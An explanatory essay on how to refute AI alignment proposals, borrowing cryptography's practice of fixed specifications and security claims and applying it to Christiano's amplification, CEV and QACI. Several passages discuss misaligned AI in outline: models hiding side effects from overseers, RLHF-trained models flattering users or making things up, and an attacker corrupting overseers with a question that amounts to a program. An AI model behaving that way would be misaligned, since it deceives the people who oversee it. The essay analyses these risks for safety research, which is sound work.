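# Underspecified and repeatedly revised AI alignment proposals, and whether critics can refute them

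## What does it take to refute a safety or security proposal?

An alignment proposal is a plan for building or training an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that it does what its designers intend. Researchers have published many such plans, often as essays or forum posts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared eleven. The proposals use different methods, but most are meant for future systems so capable that the people in charge could not fully check their work.

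One of the simplest proposals comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted to build AI around human approval. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay copied to the alignment theory website Arbital, he imagines a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before each step, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The idea is attractive because people do not want an AI to lie to them, so an agent that does only what its supervisor would rate highly should not lie. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later summary, warns that the idea "sounds much simpler than it is".

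A critic who expects Arthur to behave badly might offer a counterexample, a described situation in which the proposal, followed as stated, gives a bad result. Say that Arthur must choose between two investment plans for Hugh, and one conceals a fraud that Hugh would miss however long he looked. Hugh would rate the fraudulent plan higher because it promises more, so Arthur picks it. A defender may reply that Hugh was never meant to consider the plans alone and would have auditors to help him. The critic may have misread the proposal, or the defender may have just changed it. Christiano's two-sentence rule is compatible with either explanation, so the argument stalls.

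Cryptographers have argued about flawed schemes for much longer than alignment researchers have, and they have worked out what a designer must write down before such an argument can be settled.

### Why designers judge their own schemes badly

A cryptographic scheme is a procedure for keeping messages secret, or for signing them so that nobody can forge the signature. Cryptanalysis is the attempt to defeat such a scheme to learn whether it is secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) explained why outsiders have to do this work in "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", published in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He reported seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week and thought the odds of any of them being secure were slim.

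Schneier's central point is that experts and beginners alike can create an algorithm that they themselves cannot break. A designer builds against the attacks he can think of, so any remaining flaw is probably one he did not think of, and he is unlikely to find it by thinking again. He would fail to break the scheme whether it was strong or weak, so his failure is poor evidence of strength. *Schneier's Law* later traced the observation to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher that nobody else can solve. Textbooks now teach the practical conclusion as standard practice. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* recommends publishing the full details of a scheme before anyone implements it, and then waiting through a long review.

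Professional expertise only partly protects a proposal from being broken. In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards, called for schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and the next year it posted 69 complete submissions. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, found that cryptanalysts had since broken 33 of them (48%), including 21 during the first round of the competition. NIST's specialists had advanced ten of the other twelve to the second round, so amateur submissions cannot account for all the breaks.

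Schneier told amateurs what to supply with a new cipher, including a description in standard notation, a comparison with earlier designs and an explanation of why the cipher resists each major attack in the literature. He asked for this partly because of the work that analysing a cipher takes. One amateur kept bringing a cipher to a cryptographer friend of Schneier's, who broke it each time, and the amateur would then change it and return. A change like this, made to a proposal or scheme in response to a particular objection or break, is called a patch. Each patch took the amateur little effort, but the cryptographer had to analyse the cipher again. The visits ended when the cryptographer laid three envelopes on the table, told the amateur that each contained an attack on his cipher, and invited him to take one and stay away until he had discovered the other two.

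Alignment researchers know this tradition. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* advises anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in alignment theory to start by exposing demonstrable flaws in existing solutions. A commenter there objected that ciphers are a special case, because "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result one can hope for with a cipher, whereas people can say much more in alignment and in most of cryptography. The objection has some force, since a designer can sometimes prove that a scheme is secure if some well-studied mathematical problem is hard. But a proof or argument can have a gap, and designers are not obviously better at spotting gaps in their own reasoning than at breaking their own ciphers.

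### What NIST requires of a submitted scheme

NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* lists six things that every submission to the 2016 call had to include, each of which makes some criticism possible.

The first item is a complete written specification, detailed enough that two readers would build or analyse the same thing. NIST requires every operation, equation and table that an implementer needs, along with the reasons for the important design decisions. The submitter must set concrete values for any adjustable parameters and explain where the constants came from, in case one was chosen to create a back door. A critic with this document knows what she is attacking, and nobody can tell her afterwards that the real scheme used a different parameter.

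Submitters must also supply Known Answer Test values, which are sample inputs paired with the exact outputs that a correct implementation produces. Before announcing an attack, a critic can test her own implementation against these values to rule out the possibility that the attack works only because of a bug in her code.

The performance analysis gives speed and memory use on a reference platform. This matters for refutation because a designer could answer many attacks by adding rounds of scrambling, which makes the scheme slower. Schneier wrote in his memo that, given enough rounds, pretty much anything is secure. With published figures, a critic can see how much slower the scheme becomes.

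The statement of expected security strength matters most to a critic because it contains the security claim, which specifies what a scheme withstands, against whom, and under which assumptions. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* shows how exact such a claim can be. For general-purpose encryption, the attacker may choose up to 2^64 ciphertexts and have them decrypted, and must still learn nothing about the message inside any other ciphertext. Defeating even the weakest permitted scheme must take at least about as much computation as searching for a 128-bit key of AES, the standard cipher. NIST estimated that this search would take 2^143 logic gates on classical hardware.

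A break is a demonstration that a scheme fails to meet its security claim. Whether an attack counts as a break therefore depends on what the designer claimed, as three cases from Bernstein's count show.

- Picnic, a signature scheme, fell to an attack that recovers the key in 2^86 operations from 2^35 of the victim's signatures, or in 2^64 operations from 2^57 signatures. Even the smaller collection runs to about 34 billion signatures, but NIST had said that it would consider attacks using up to 2^64, so the attack counts.
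- LEDAkem, an encryption scheme, suffered a fast attack with chosen ciphertexts during the first round. This was not a break, because the designers had not claimed to withstand attackers of that kind. (Cryptanalysts broke it later by another route.)
- HILA5 fell to an attack with fewer than 6,000 queries, yet one public tally did not list it as attacked, because its compilers recorded HILA5 as claiming only a weaker kind of security. Bernstein, who had helped to devise the attack, could answer by pointing to the original submission, which made the stronger claim.

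The remaining two items cover the scheme's weaknesses. The designer must summarise the known attacks and estimate the resources each requires, so that a critic can start where earlier critics stopped. He must also list the scheme's limitations along with its advantages. A critic can then tell whether a weakness she finds is new or one the designer has already conceded.

NIST also encourages submitters to publish deliberately weak parameter sets for analysts to practise on. The Keccak Team, which designed the function behind the SHA-3 hashing standard, did something similar in *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest*. It released versions of the function with between 1 and 12 rounds, against 24 in the standard, and set precise targets such as finding an input for a given 80-bit output. Researchers solved that task for three rounds of the 400-bit version in 2017. The Keccak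 Team has since congratulated a group at Tsinghua University on solving it for four, using about 2^58.7 runs of the reduced function. Critics can thus make measurable progress against a scheme without defeating it, and everyone can see how far the best attack remains from the full design.

This paperwork produces a version, a dated, fixed statement of a proposal or scheme that critics can judge on its own. Bernstein counted only the 2017 versions, so the original Picnic stays on his list as broken even though its designers produced a new version that avoided the attack. NIST permits revision between rounds, as it did again for the nine signature schemes in its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

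### The same list applied to an alignment proposal

Few alignment posts follow a template, and some are far more careful than others. The table compares NIST's items with what an informal post usually supplies, using Christiano's rule as an example where useful.

| NIST's item | What an informal alignment post usually supplies |
|---|---|
| Complete written specification | A procedure in prose. Christiano's rule leaves open how Arthur estimates a rating, how long "at length" is, and which actions Arthur compares. |
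| Performance analysis | Some discussion of whether the method could compete with less careful ones, rarely with figures. |
| Test values | Illustrative stories at most. Two readers have no way to check that they have the same Arthur in mind. |
| Expected security strength | A hope that the system will do what people want, seldom tied to a level of capability or a tolerable rate of failure. |
| Analysis of known attacks | Objections and replies, partly in the comments, with no common measure of how serious each objection is. |
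| Advantages and limitations | Often a candid list of open problems, though it may be unclear which ones the author counts as part of the proposal. |

Hubinger's survey partly provides a common list. It judges all eleven proposals under four headings. Outer alignment concerns whether people would be happy with a system that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system would pursue that objective or some other one. Training competitiveness concerns whether developers could build the system at a reasonable cost, and performance competitiveness concerns whether it would perform as well as its rivals. These headings cover roughly the same ground as NIST's security strength and performance analysis, but they lack a threshold, like the 2^143 gates, beyond which everyone would agree that a proposal had failed.

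AI companies sometimes present their proposals informally too. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares its strategy to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It argues that developers should have safeguards that let them correct course if they turn out to have built a misaligned model. The comparison conveys the aim quickly, but a critic can't refute a comparison and has to ask how reliably each particular safeguard would catch a misaligned model.

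The comparison is a little unfair. A NIST submitter describes an algorithm that already runs, whereas Christiano was describing an agent that nobody knew how to build, so nobody could supply test values for it. Early ideas also deserve discussion before anyone can specify them. Still, whatever the reason for the gaps in the table, they cause critics two problems.

A proposal may be too incomplete to refute. For example, "at length" could reasonably mean that Hugh considers the plans alone or that he has auditors. The concealed fraud defeats Arthur on the first reading but may not on the second. A critic can refute one reading, but she cannot refute the proposal until somebody specifies which reading is meant.

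A proposal may also change once a critic has shown it to be wrong. If Christiano had written plainly that Hugh works alone, the counterexample would have succeeded, and he could have responded by adding the auditors. Such a revision need not be dishonest. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, wrote that most good cryptographic systems became good through a cycle of breaking and fixing. But the critic's result does not automatically carry over to the new version, so she must find a fraud that the auditors would also miss. If she finds one, the defender can revise the proposal again, for example by hiring better auditors.

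In an informal debate it can be very hard to tell which of these has happened, because the defender mentions auditors in both cases and may sincerely believe he had them in mind all along. A dated specification would settle it. If the document includes the auditors, the critic attacked something nobody proposed. If it has Hugh working alone, she refuted that version, and the auditors are a patch.

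## How can a vague proposal answer every objection and still fail?

By 2018, Christiano's main proposal was iterated amplification, a plan for combining many copies of a weak, trusted agent into a stronger one. In the first step, amplification, a person receives a question too hard for her, splits it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Together they can answer questions that neither she nor the assistant could answer alone. In the second step, distillation, developers train a new model to give the group's answers directly, without delegating. The new model then becomes the assistant in the next round. Each round should make the system more capable, and if neither step introduces bad aims, the system should remain as trustworthy as the person it started with.

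Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued with Christiano about this plan several times. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, he complained that it had "a lot of free variables". A free variable is a design choice that a proposal leaves open, so its author can settle it differently in reply to different objections. Yudkowsky wrote that when he raised an objection, Christiano would answer part of it in a way that seemed to make another difficulty worse. He could find no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole plan worked. He also warned that he might be criticising a straw version, because he did not claim he could state Christiano's view as Christiano would.

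### Four objections to two open choices

Much of the argument depends on two choices: how closely the trained model must imitate people and how long each copy works before it stops.

Yudkowsky found exact imitation attractive because it would avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a decent person would not have this problem, since its work would have only the properties of the person's own work.

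Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to build a program that could beat the historical Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar could not distinguish from his. Likewise, a person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people exactly would therefore have to be superintelligent, and developers would need to control that dangerous AI before they could carry out the proposal.

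A weaker AI might be enough if approximate imitation will do, but then whether it can be trusted depends on the kind of error it makes. Yudkowsky would trust a model that behaved like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, if developers knew for certain that this was the only difference. He would not trust a model merely because people could not tell it from a human, since it might still have any side effect that people cannot detect.

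Yudkowsky understood each copy to be limited to one day of work. He imagined an office of people who each live for a day and pass messages without seeing the whole computation. He called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Just as the man cannot use those messages to order food he likes, the clerks cannot steer a computation that none of them understands, even if they are decent people.

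Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that has no obvious everyday metaphor. He asked how a series of agents could invent it if each had only one day, started out knowing only arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the end of the day. He thought they would either fail or end up blindly running a program cleverer than themselves, and their good intentions would then not affect what it did.

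Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do good things. But if each example takes a person a month to produce, developers cannot collect enough of them to train on.

### Why it is not enough to answer each objection

The table shows how each combination of choices fares if Yudkowsky is right on all four points, the longer working life is a month, and a month is long enough to remove the worry about understanding.

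| Setting | Needs an AI that is already dangerous | Allows hidden side effects | Nobody understands the whole | Training examples cost too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation, one day | Fails | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Exact imitation, one month | Fails | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Approximate imitation, one day | Survives | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Approximate imitation, one month | Survives | Fails | Survives | Fails |

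Every column contains a setting that survives, so a defender always has an answer to the objection in front of him. But every row contains a failure, so no setting works. Writing A(s, o) for "setting s answers objection o", the two claims are:

- For every objection o there is a setting s such that A(s, o).
- There is a setting s such that, for every objection o, A(s, o).

The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse. A restaurant may be able to feed each of ten guests without having a single dish that all ten can eat. A developer can build only one setting at a time, so the scheme can work only if the second claim is true.

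A vague proposal can have an answer to each objection even if no single version of it answers them all. This is easy to overlook because people raise objections one at a time. A critic says that exact imitation would take too many resources, and the defender replies that approximate imitation will do. Later the critic raises hidden side effects, and the defender replies that a faithful copy of a decent person would not produce any. Both replies are reasonable, but the second assumes a faithful copy after the first settled for an approximate one, and the defender may not notice the change. Someone who submits a cryptographic algorithm to NIST can't make this switch, because they must give concrete values for its adjustable parameters before anyone attacks it.

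The table makes Yudkowsky's case look tidier than it is, since both choices come in degrees. In the comments, one participant asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could match one scientist who thought for a year. A sceptic granted that they plausibly could, because a week leaves time to absorb earlier work and add to it, but he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match even one scientist with a week. Another commenter was less sure that a week was enough, and imagined a scientist who spends all of it catching up and then vanishes. Some period between a day and a month may still avoid both objections, and a table with two values for each choice would not show it.

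Yudkowsky allowed for degrees of imitation. He used D for the amount of imperfection that the scheme permits and listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in it:

- Developers can build AIs that imitate people to within D, and that imitate groups of such imitations, before somebody else's unaligned AI ends the world.
- The imitations remain as good as the people they copy, despite the imperfection.
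- Together they are capable enough to do something that matters on a world scale, and their good intentions still govern the whole.
- Developers can trust the AIs that do the imitating, or can combine untrusted ones at a bearable cost. He suggested a slowdown nearer to 20 times than a million times.

D must be the same on every line. A looser standard of imitation makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

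Yudkowsky reported that he could not see a suitable D. This is weak evidence that none exists, just as a designer's failure to break his own cipher is weak evidence that it is secure. But the proposer can settle the matter by giving one complete setting that survives the known objections, which is much less work than the critic's task of ruling out every setting. It is therefore fair to ask the proposer to pick one, at least once he claims to have a solution.

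Christiano wrote that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have finished with the alignment problem, and that the main question was which directions were most promising. Yudkowsky agreed that incomplete proposals were normal in the field, said he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align an advanced AI either, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Yudkowsky's objection counts heavily against anyone who treats amplification as a finished plan, but less against someone who thinks the missing settings are worth looking for.

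### Christiano's reply

Christiano called the objections "legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but not with his account of what Christiano believed. Christiano thought a system becomes misaligned when some process inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He did not argue that a system made of trustworthy parts must be trustworthy. He also thought exact imitation implausible and did not rely on it. Under his plan, an imperfect copy might make many mistakes, but they would leave it less competent without giving it harmful aims.

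One reader's summary of Christiano's proposal said that there was no pressure towards misalignment. This alarmed a commenter, who thought there obviously was, as there is whenever one person hires another to act for them. He accused Christiano of deluding himself that he had removed this pressure. Christiano answered that removing it was his goal and asked where he had claimed to have done so. When a proposal is informal, readers who pass it on can easily restate a goal as a claim.

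Christiano relied on two further components to deal with hidden side effects. In informed oversight, a smarter agent checks a weaker one and can see some of its reasoning, for example through a separate model that shares the weaker agent's network weights and generates explanations. The overseer should then be able to tell when an action has a bad side effect. The other component, a set of techniques for worst-case performance, would find situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, prove that it won't, or reveal enough of its internal workings to explain why it won't. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible. A critic could therefore argue against the proposal by trying to show that one of them can't be solved.

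In another part of the exchange, Yudkowsky had no fixed version of the proposal to attack, and he made careful estimates for a component that Christiano no longer favoured. He remembered a plan to train a million predictors, compare them, test their disagreements against real people and discard any that proved unfaithful. He estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thinking, and that the system would run about a million times slower than one built without these precautions. Christiano thought that far fewer samples would probably do. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold one almost certainly would be. But he had listed the large group of predictors only as one possible approach, and he had since become pessimistic about it and moved to other methods.

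Informed oversight changes the two rows of the table for approximate imitation. In both, the proposal used to fail because an imitator could hide side effects, and now it fails only if the overseer cannot detect those side effects. However, the overseer has to be smarter than the model it checks, and Christiano hoped to get such an overseer from amplification. This works only if a group of limited agents can understand more than its members do, which Yudkowsky denied in his objection about one-day workers. So the fix for hidden side effects depends on the answer to a different objection, and Yudkowsky had not accepted that answer.

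Adding any component has a similar effect. If each of two new components may be present or absent, the four settings in the table become sixteen. A critic who has shown that the original four fail has shown nothing about the other twelve. But the proposer hasn't shown that any of the twelve works either, and the new components bring their own difficulties.

Christiano also suggested running experiments, which can settle questions that adding another component cannot. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, not to have a machine invent Hessian-free optimization, which was far beyond the technology of 2018. Running such a test requires deciding how long each person works and what they may see, which fixes at least those variables.

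In the comments, a defender of the scheme predicted that within about one to two years there would be good demonstrations that people could break down work of this kind without blindly following rules. When another commenter asked two years later whether they had appeared, the defender said he thought they had not. He reported reasonable progress, though much slower than he had hoped, and invited people to check again in a year and count continued failure as further evidence. Because he had given a date, others could check his prediction, though a delay like this does not show that the idea is wrong.

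### A prize for refuting an unclear idea

In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He warned in the announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), that the contest was not "intended to be 'fair'". He wrote that he had not explained his ideas clearly, so even if they were completely wrong, it might be hard for anyone to say why. He added that the purpose of the contest was not to let him call the approach promising if nobody proved it doomed.

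Christiano divided the prize money among three entries. The largest prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is roughly the disposition to accept correction and stay helpful. William Saunders won $2,000, a fifth of the total, for explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about it. Christiano classed this as a clarification of the proposal, not a new observation.

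In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders pointed out that readers could form two different pictures of the human overseer from Christiano's writings. In one, a high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as she likes. She can use her common sense, and developers could try a version of this immediately. But with so much material, she might read something that corrupts her, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, and pass it on to other copies of herself.

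A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very small pieces of a task. Christiano guessed that about 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and 10^30 would probably not, which Saunders translated as roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. With so few possible inputs, one could work out the overseer's response to each in advance and replace her with a lookup table. Such an overseer would be much harder to corrupt, but she could not use knowledge that people apply only when they see a whole task. A translator, for instance, needs more than a few words of context.

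Saunders noticed that this could mislead supporters as well as critics. Someone might find amplification plausible because the high-bandwidth version seems natural and avoids some hard problems, and then become more confident because Christiano thinks it could work. But Christiano's optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version, so the supporter has added together the advantages of two incompatible designs. Saunders advised people to say which version they are evaluating and count only the considerations that apply to it. He became more nervous about the approach after doing so.

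A commenter on the prize announcement raised the same tension as an objection. The commenter argued that the system can be aligned if the overseer breaks tasks into small enough pieces, and can perform as well as the best alternatives if she doesn't, but cannot do both. Christiano replied that he was trying to compete only with a particular set of AI techniques, and that he had left out the separate problem of learning from human expertise that comes mixed with human flaws. He answered the objection by narrowing his claim without changing the design. LEDAkem's designers also made a narrow claim, which is legitimate, but they settled theirs before the attack, whereas readers of Christiano's work had come away expecting both alignment and top performance. He accepted that he should state the problem more carefully.

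A later restatement of the agenda, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, had the explicit policy of being "wrong rather than vague". Readers can correct a wrong statement, but they may not discover that they disagree with a vague one.

### Results that cover a whole class of proposals

Christiano told entrants that pointing out another possible problem with his approach would not do much to persuade him, because he already knew it had many. He wanted critics to "play both sides" by raising a problem, trying the plausible responses and showing that they systematically fail. He later developed this into a method in which a builder and a breaker take turns. In the announcement he described the aim as "a universal quantifier over potential solutions". A critic who achieves this has a class-wide result, which is a proof or argument that every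 proposal of a given kind fails, whatever its details. Such a result rules out every row of the table, as well as any rows that might be added later.

Someone asked how this could be possible, since even if a critic stated the problem formally and proved that it had no solution, a different formal statement might capture the same idea and have one. Christiano replied that he had not meant a literal universal quantifier, just as cryptographers do not face one, and that an informal argument could be enough if it convinced people that they would not find a way round. He doubted that a mathematical proof would be convincing on its own, because there are so many ways to formalise the problem.

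Christiano also gave examples of arguments that had ruled out lines of work for him, none of which used heavy mathematics. One concerned a plan to repair an idealised method of prediction by changing the weights on its hypotheses. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that a slightly wrong weight would make the plan fail, which made him very sceptical of any such repair.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) used mathematics to analyze proposals in which an AI learns what people want by watching what they do. This technique is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers usually assume that the person being observed acts rationally, apart from some random noise. But real people make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

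The proof uses three objects. A policy π gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function R represents what she wants by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p represents how she reasons, including all her biases, by turning a reward function into a policy. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such p(R) = π. This is easy to prove, because p can ignore R and always produce π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with what the person does.

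A game of poker illustrates the difficulty. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has judged from the probabilities that his hand is worse. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that his hand is better. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

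The result is powerful because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows Alice's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. A defender therefore can't reply that a future version will collect more data or watch her in more places. The practical consequences could also be serious. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the result the AI gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Without further information, the AI can't rule that reward function out.

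A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and a preference for simplicity usually helps. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found three absurd explanations that do extremely well:

- The person wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
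- She wants to perform whichever action she in fact performs, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid every action she performs, and is perfectly irrational.

These absurd explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for the pair (p, R) needs only a small addition to become a program for π. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π, and each absurd one adds only a few lines to that program.

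Simplicity also fails to distinguish the true explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) correctly describes Alice, then (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel. It is also about as short. An AI that relied on simplicity could conclude that Alice wants the opposite of what she really wants and is very bad at getting it.

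Part of the argument is less secure because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly. This restriction is mild, because anyone designing a language to favour the right answer would already need to know that answer.

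They also conjecture that any sensible explanation of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include all the details of her biases. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not rescue the approach, because the sensible explanation could beat the absurd ones only by a small margin, and its opposite would still do about as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann responded to several suggested ways around the theorem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because for each there is at least one absurd explanation that keeps it very simple. Others proposed that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude the three explanations above, but one could divide all possible situations into two groups and use a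 different absurd explanation in each. Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that this construction is always simpler than a sensible explanation. They said only that there was no reason to think a sensible one would be simpler.

The theorem still allows an AI to infer preferences if its designers build in what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that do not come from observation. For example, most people would find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. This assumes that she acts sensibly when she has the facts, which her behaviour alone can't establish. People often agree about what others want, so they must share many such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set of these would be enough for an AI to learn the rest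 from data.

They also considered looking inside the agent. If Alice ran on readable code, they could see whether she was estimating the strength of Bob's cards or reading his manner. But this only helps if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

When a theorem applies to a whole class of proposals, a defender has to say which condition of the theorem his proposal does not meet, rather than reply that his version is different in some unspecified way. He also has to state any normative assumption he relies on, so the critic can examine it. Researchers have used theorems in the same way against proposals for AI systems that accept being shut down.

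But the result applies only to proposals within the class, and amplification appears to lie outside it. When an entrant in the prize contest objected that human values are too incoherent to infer, Christiano answered that his scheme was "definitely not built on" observing people's behaviour and inferring their values. Another entrant argued that corrigibility, which the scheme needs, makes no sense without a full understanding of human values. If that is right, amplification will have to acquire that understanding, but it could do so by asking people as well as watching them.

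The third prize-winning entry, by Eric Langlois, came closer to an argument against amplification in general. It concerned the low-bandwidth version, which gives each overseer only small inputs to protect them from corruption. Langlois argued that the overseers together could probably still carry out any computation, as a general-purpose computer can. An attacker might then submit a question that amounts to a program, and the group would run it without any member seeing anything suspicious. Systems acquire the ability to run any computation very easily, often by accident, so he expected any version useful for general questions to have it. A designer can't avoid the argument by adjusting a detail, because a version without this ability wouldn't be useful for general questions.

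But Langlois had argued only that this was likely, and an attacker can't necessarily exploit a system just because it can run any program. Drawing on a point from Saunders, he added that designers might have to accept the risk and hope that harmful inputs were rare or hard to find, although overseers who see only small pieces would also have more trouble noticing them. Christiano paid him $3,000 and called the entry a reason to think that this kind of protection would be harder to achieve than people might expect.

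## How precisely are today's alignment proposals stated?

Langlois could argue against low-bandwidth amplification because Christiano had described it in enough detail to reason about what it would do. Many alignment proposals are less specific, and a few are more so. They fall roughly into four levels of detail.

| Level | Example | What a critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: a result the author wants | OpenAI's 2022 goal of AI that is value aligned and follows human intent | Argue that the aim is wrong or ambiguous. She can't show that the method fails, because there isn't one yet. |
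| Sketch: the main parts of a method, with important terms or choices left open | Coherent extrapolated volition | Refute one way of filling in the gaps, or ask the author to choose one. |
| Procedure: instructions another team could follow | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Carry it out and measure what happens. |
| Formal claim: an exact statement of what follows from which assumptions | QACI, which attempts this | Look for an error in the reasoning, or attack an assumption. |

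Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a proposal stated as a procedure. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Any team with enough money can repeat this and count how often the resulting model flatters its users or makes things up. But people can only reward what they can judge, so a model's good behaviour on questions they understand is weak evidence of how it will behave on questions they don't.

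### Coherent extrapolated volition

Pessimists about alignment have also written proposals that are sketches. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone is close to aligning a superintelligence, but he has proposed a goal for one, to be used if its builders were extremely confident that they could give it a complicated goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal, usually called CEV. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only where most of these improved people would agree. For example, it would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would object to that, but it would let them choose their own pizza toppings.

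Yudkowsky acknowledges that even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seem complicated and depend on value judgements. Developers might first have to build an AI that understands what they mean and then ask it to carry out CEV. He therefore advises against CEV for a first advanced AI and prefers a system with a limited task.

CEV also doesn't specify how to combine conflicting wishes. One candidate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which representatives of different views negotiate. In the original version, they compare each deal with what would happen if one of them, chosen at random, became dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives too much power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would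 be good. If an empty future counts as 0 and a heaven as 1, then a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly worse than an empty future. The 1% could demand every resource in exchange for doing no harm, and the others would be better off accepting than risking a random dictator.

In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's objection was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator. But the objection refuted only the version of CEV that uses a random dictator, and CEV's definition never required one.

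Bad results would be hard to count against CEV for a similar reason. If the AI found that people's improved wishes agreed on nothing, Arbital advises the builders to assume that their definition of those wishes was probably silly and to rethink it. They would need a different idea of what it means to help people only if every reasonable definition failed. A note adds that a project should not expect to make a dozen attempts, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

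Adding detail has not solved this. One worry was that most people, even when improved, might vote for a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI check whether the project's contributors, if improved, would approve the result. If they would not, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. Each of these steps still relies on extrapolating what people would want, and nobody has defined how to do that.

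### QACI

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, has tried to replace such phrases with mathematics. Her plan, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), is to give an AI an exact mathematical problem whose solution is an action that saves the world, as she explains in a dialogue between anime characters.

The AI receives a function that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1, and it returns a single action with the highest expected score it can find. The function has roughly this form:

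score(a) = Σ P(h) × M(h) × V(a, h)

The sum runs over hypotheses h about the world. P(h) is the prior probability of h, M(h) is how well h matches our world, and V(a, h) is how good action a would be if h were true. The formula defines V by picking out particular people within its description of the world and using the scores they would decide on, rather than a list of human values written by programmers.

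Nobody could calculate this sum, because it involves the histories of whole universes. Leake expects a capable AI to make good guesses about it, much as a person can guess what a friend is thinking about without simulating physics from the Big Bang. The AI would act once and then halt, and she expects that action to be building and launching a better AI.

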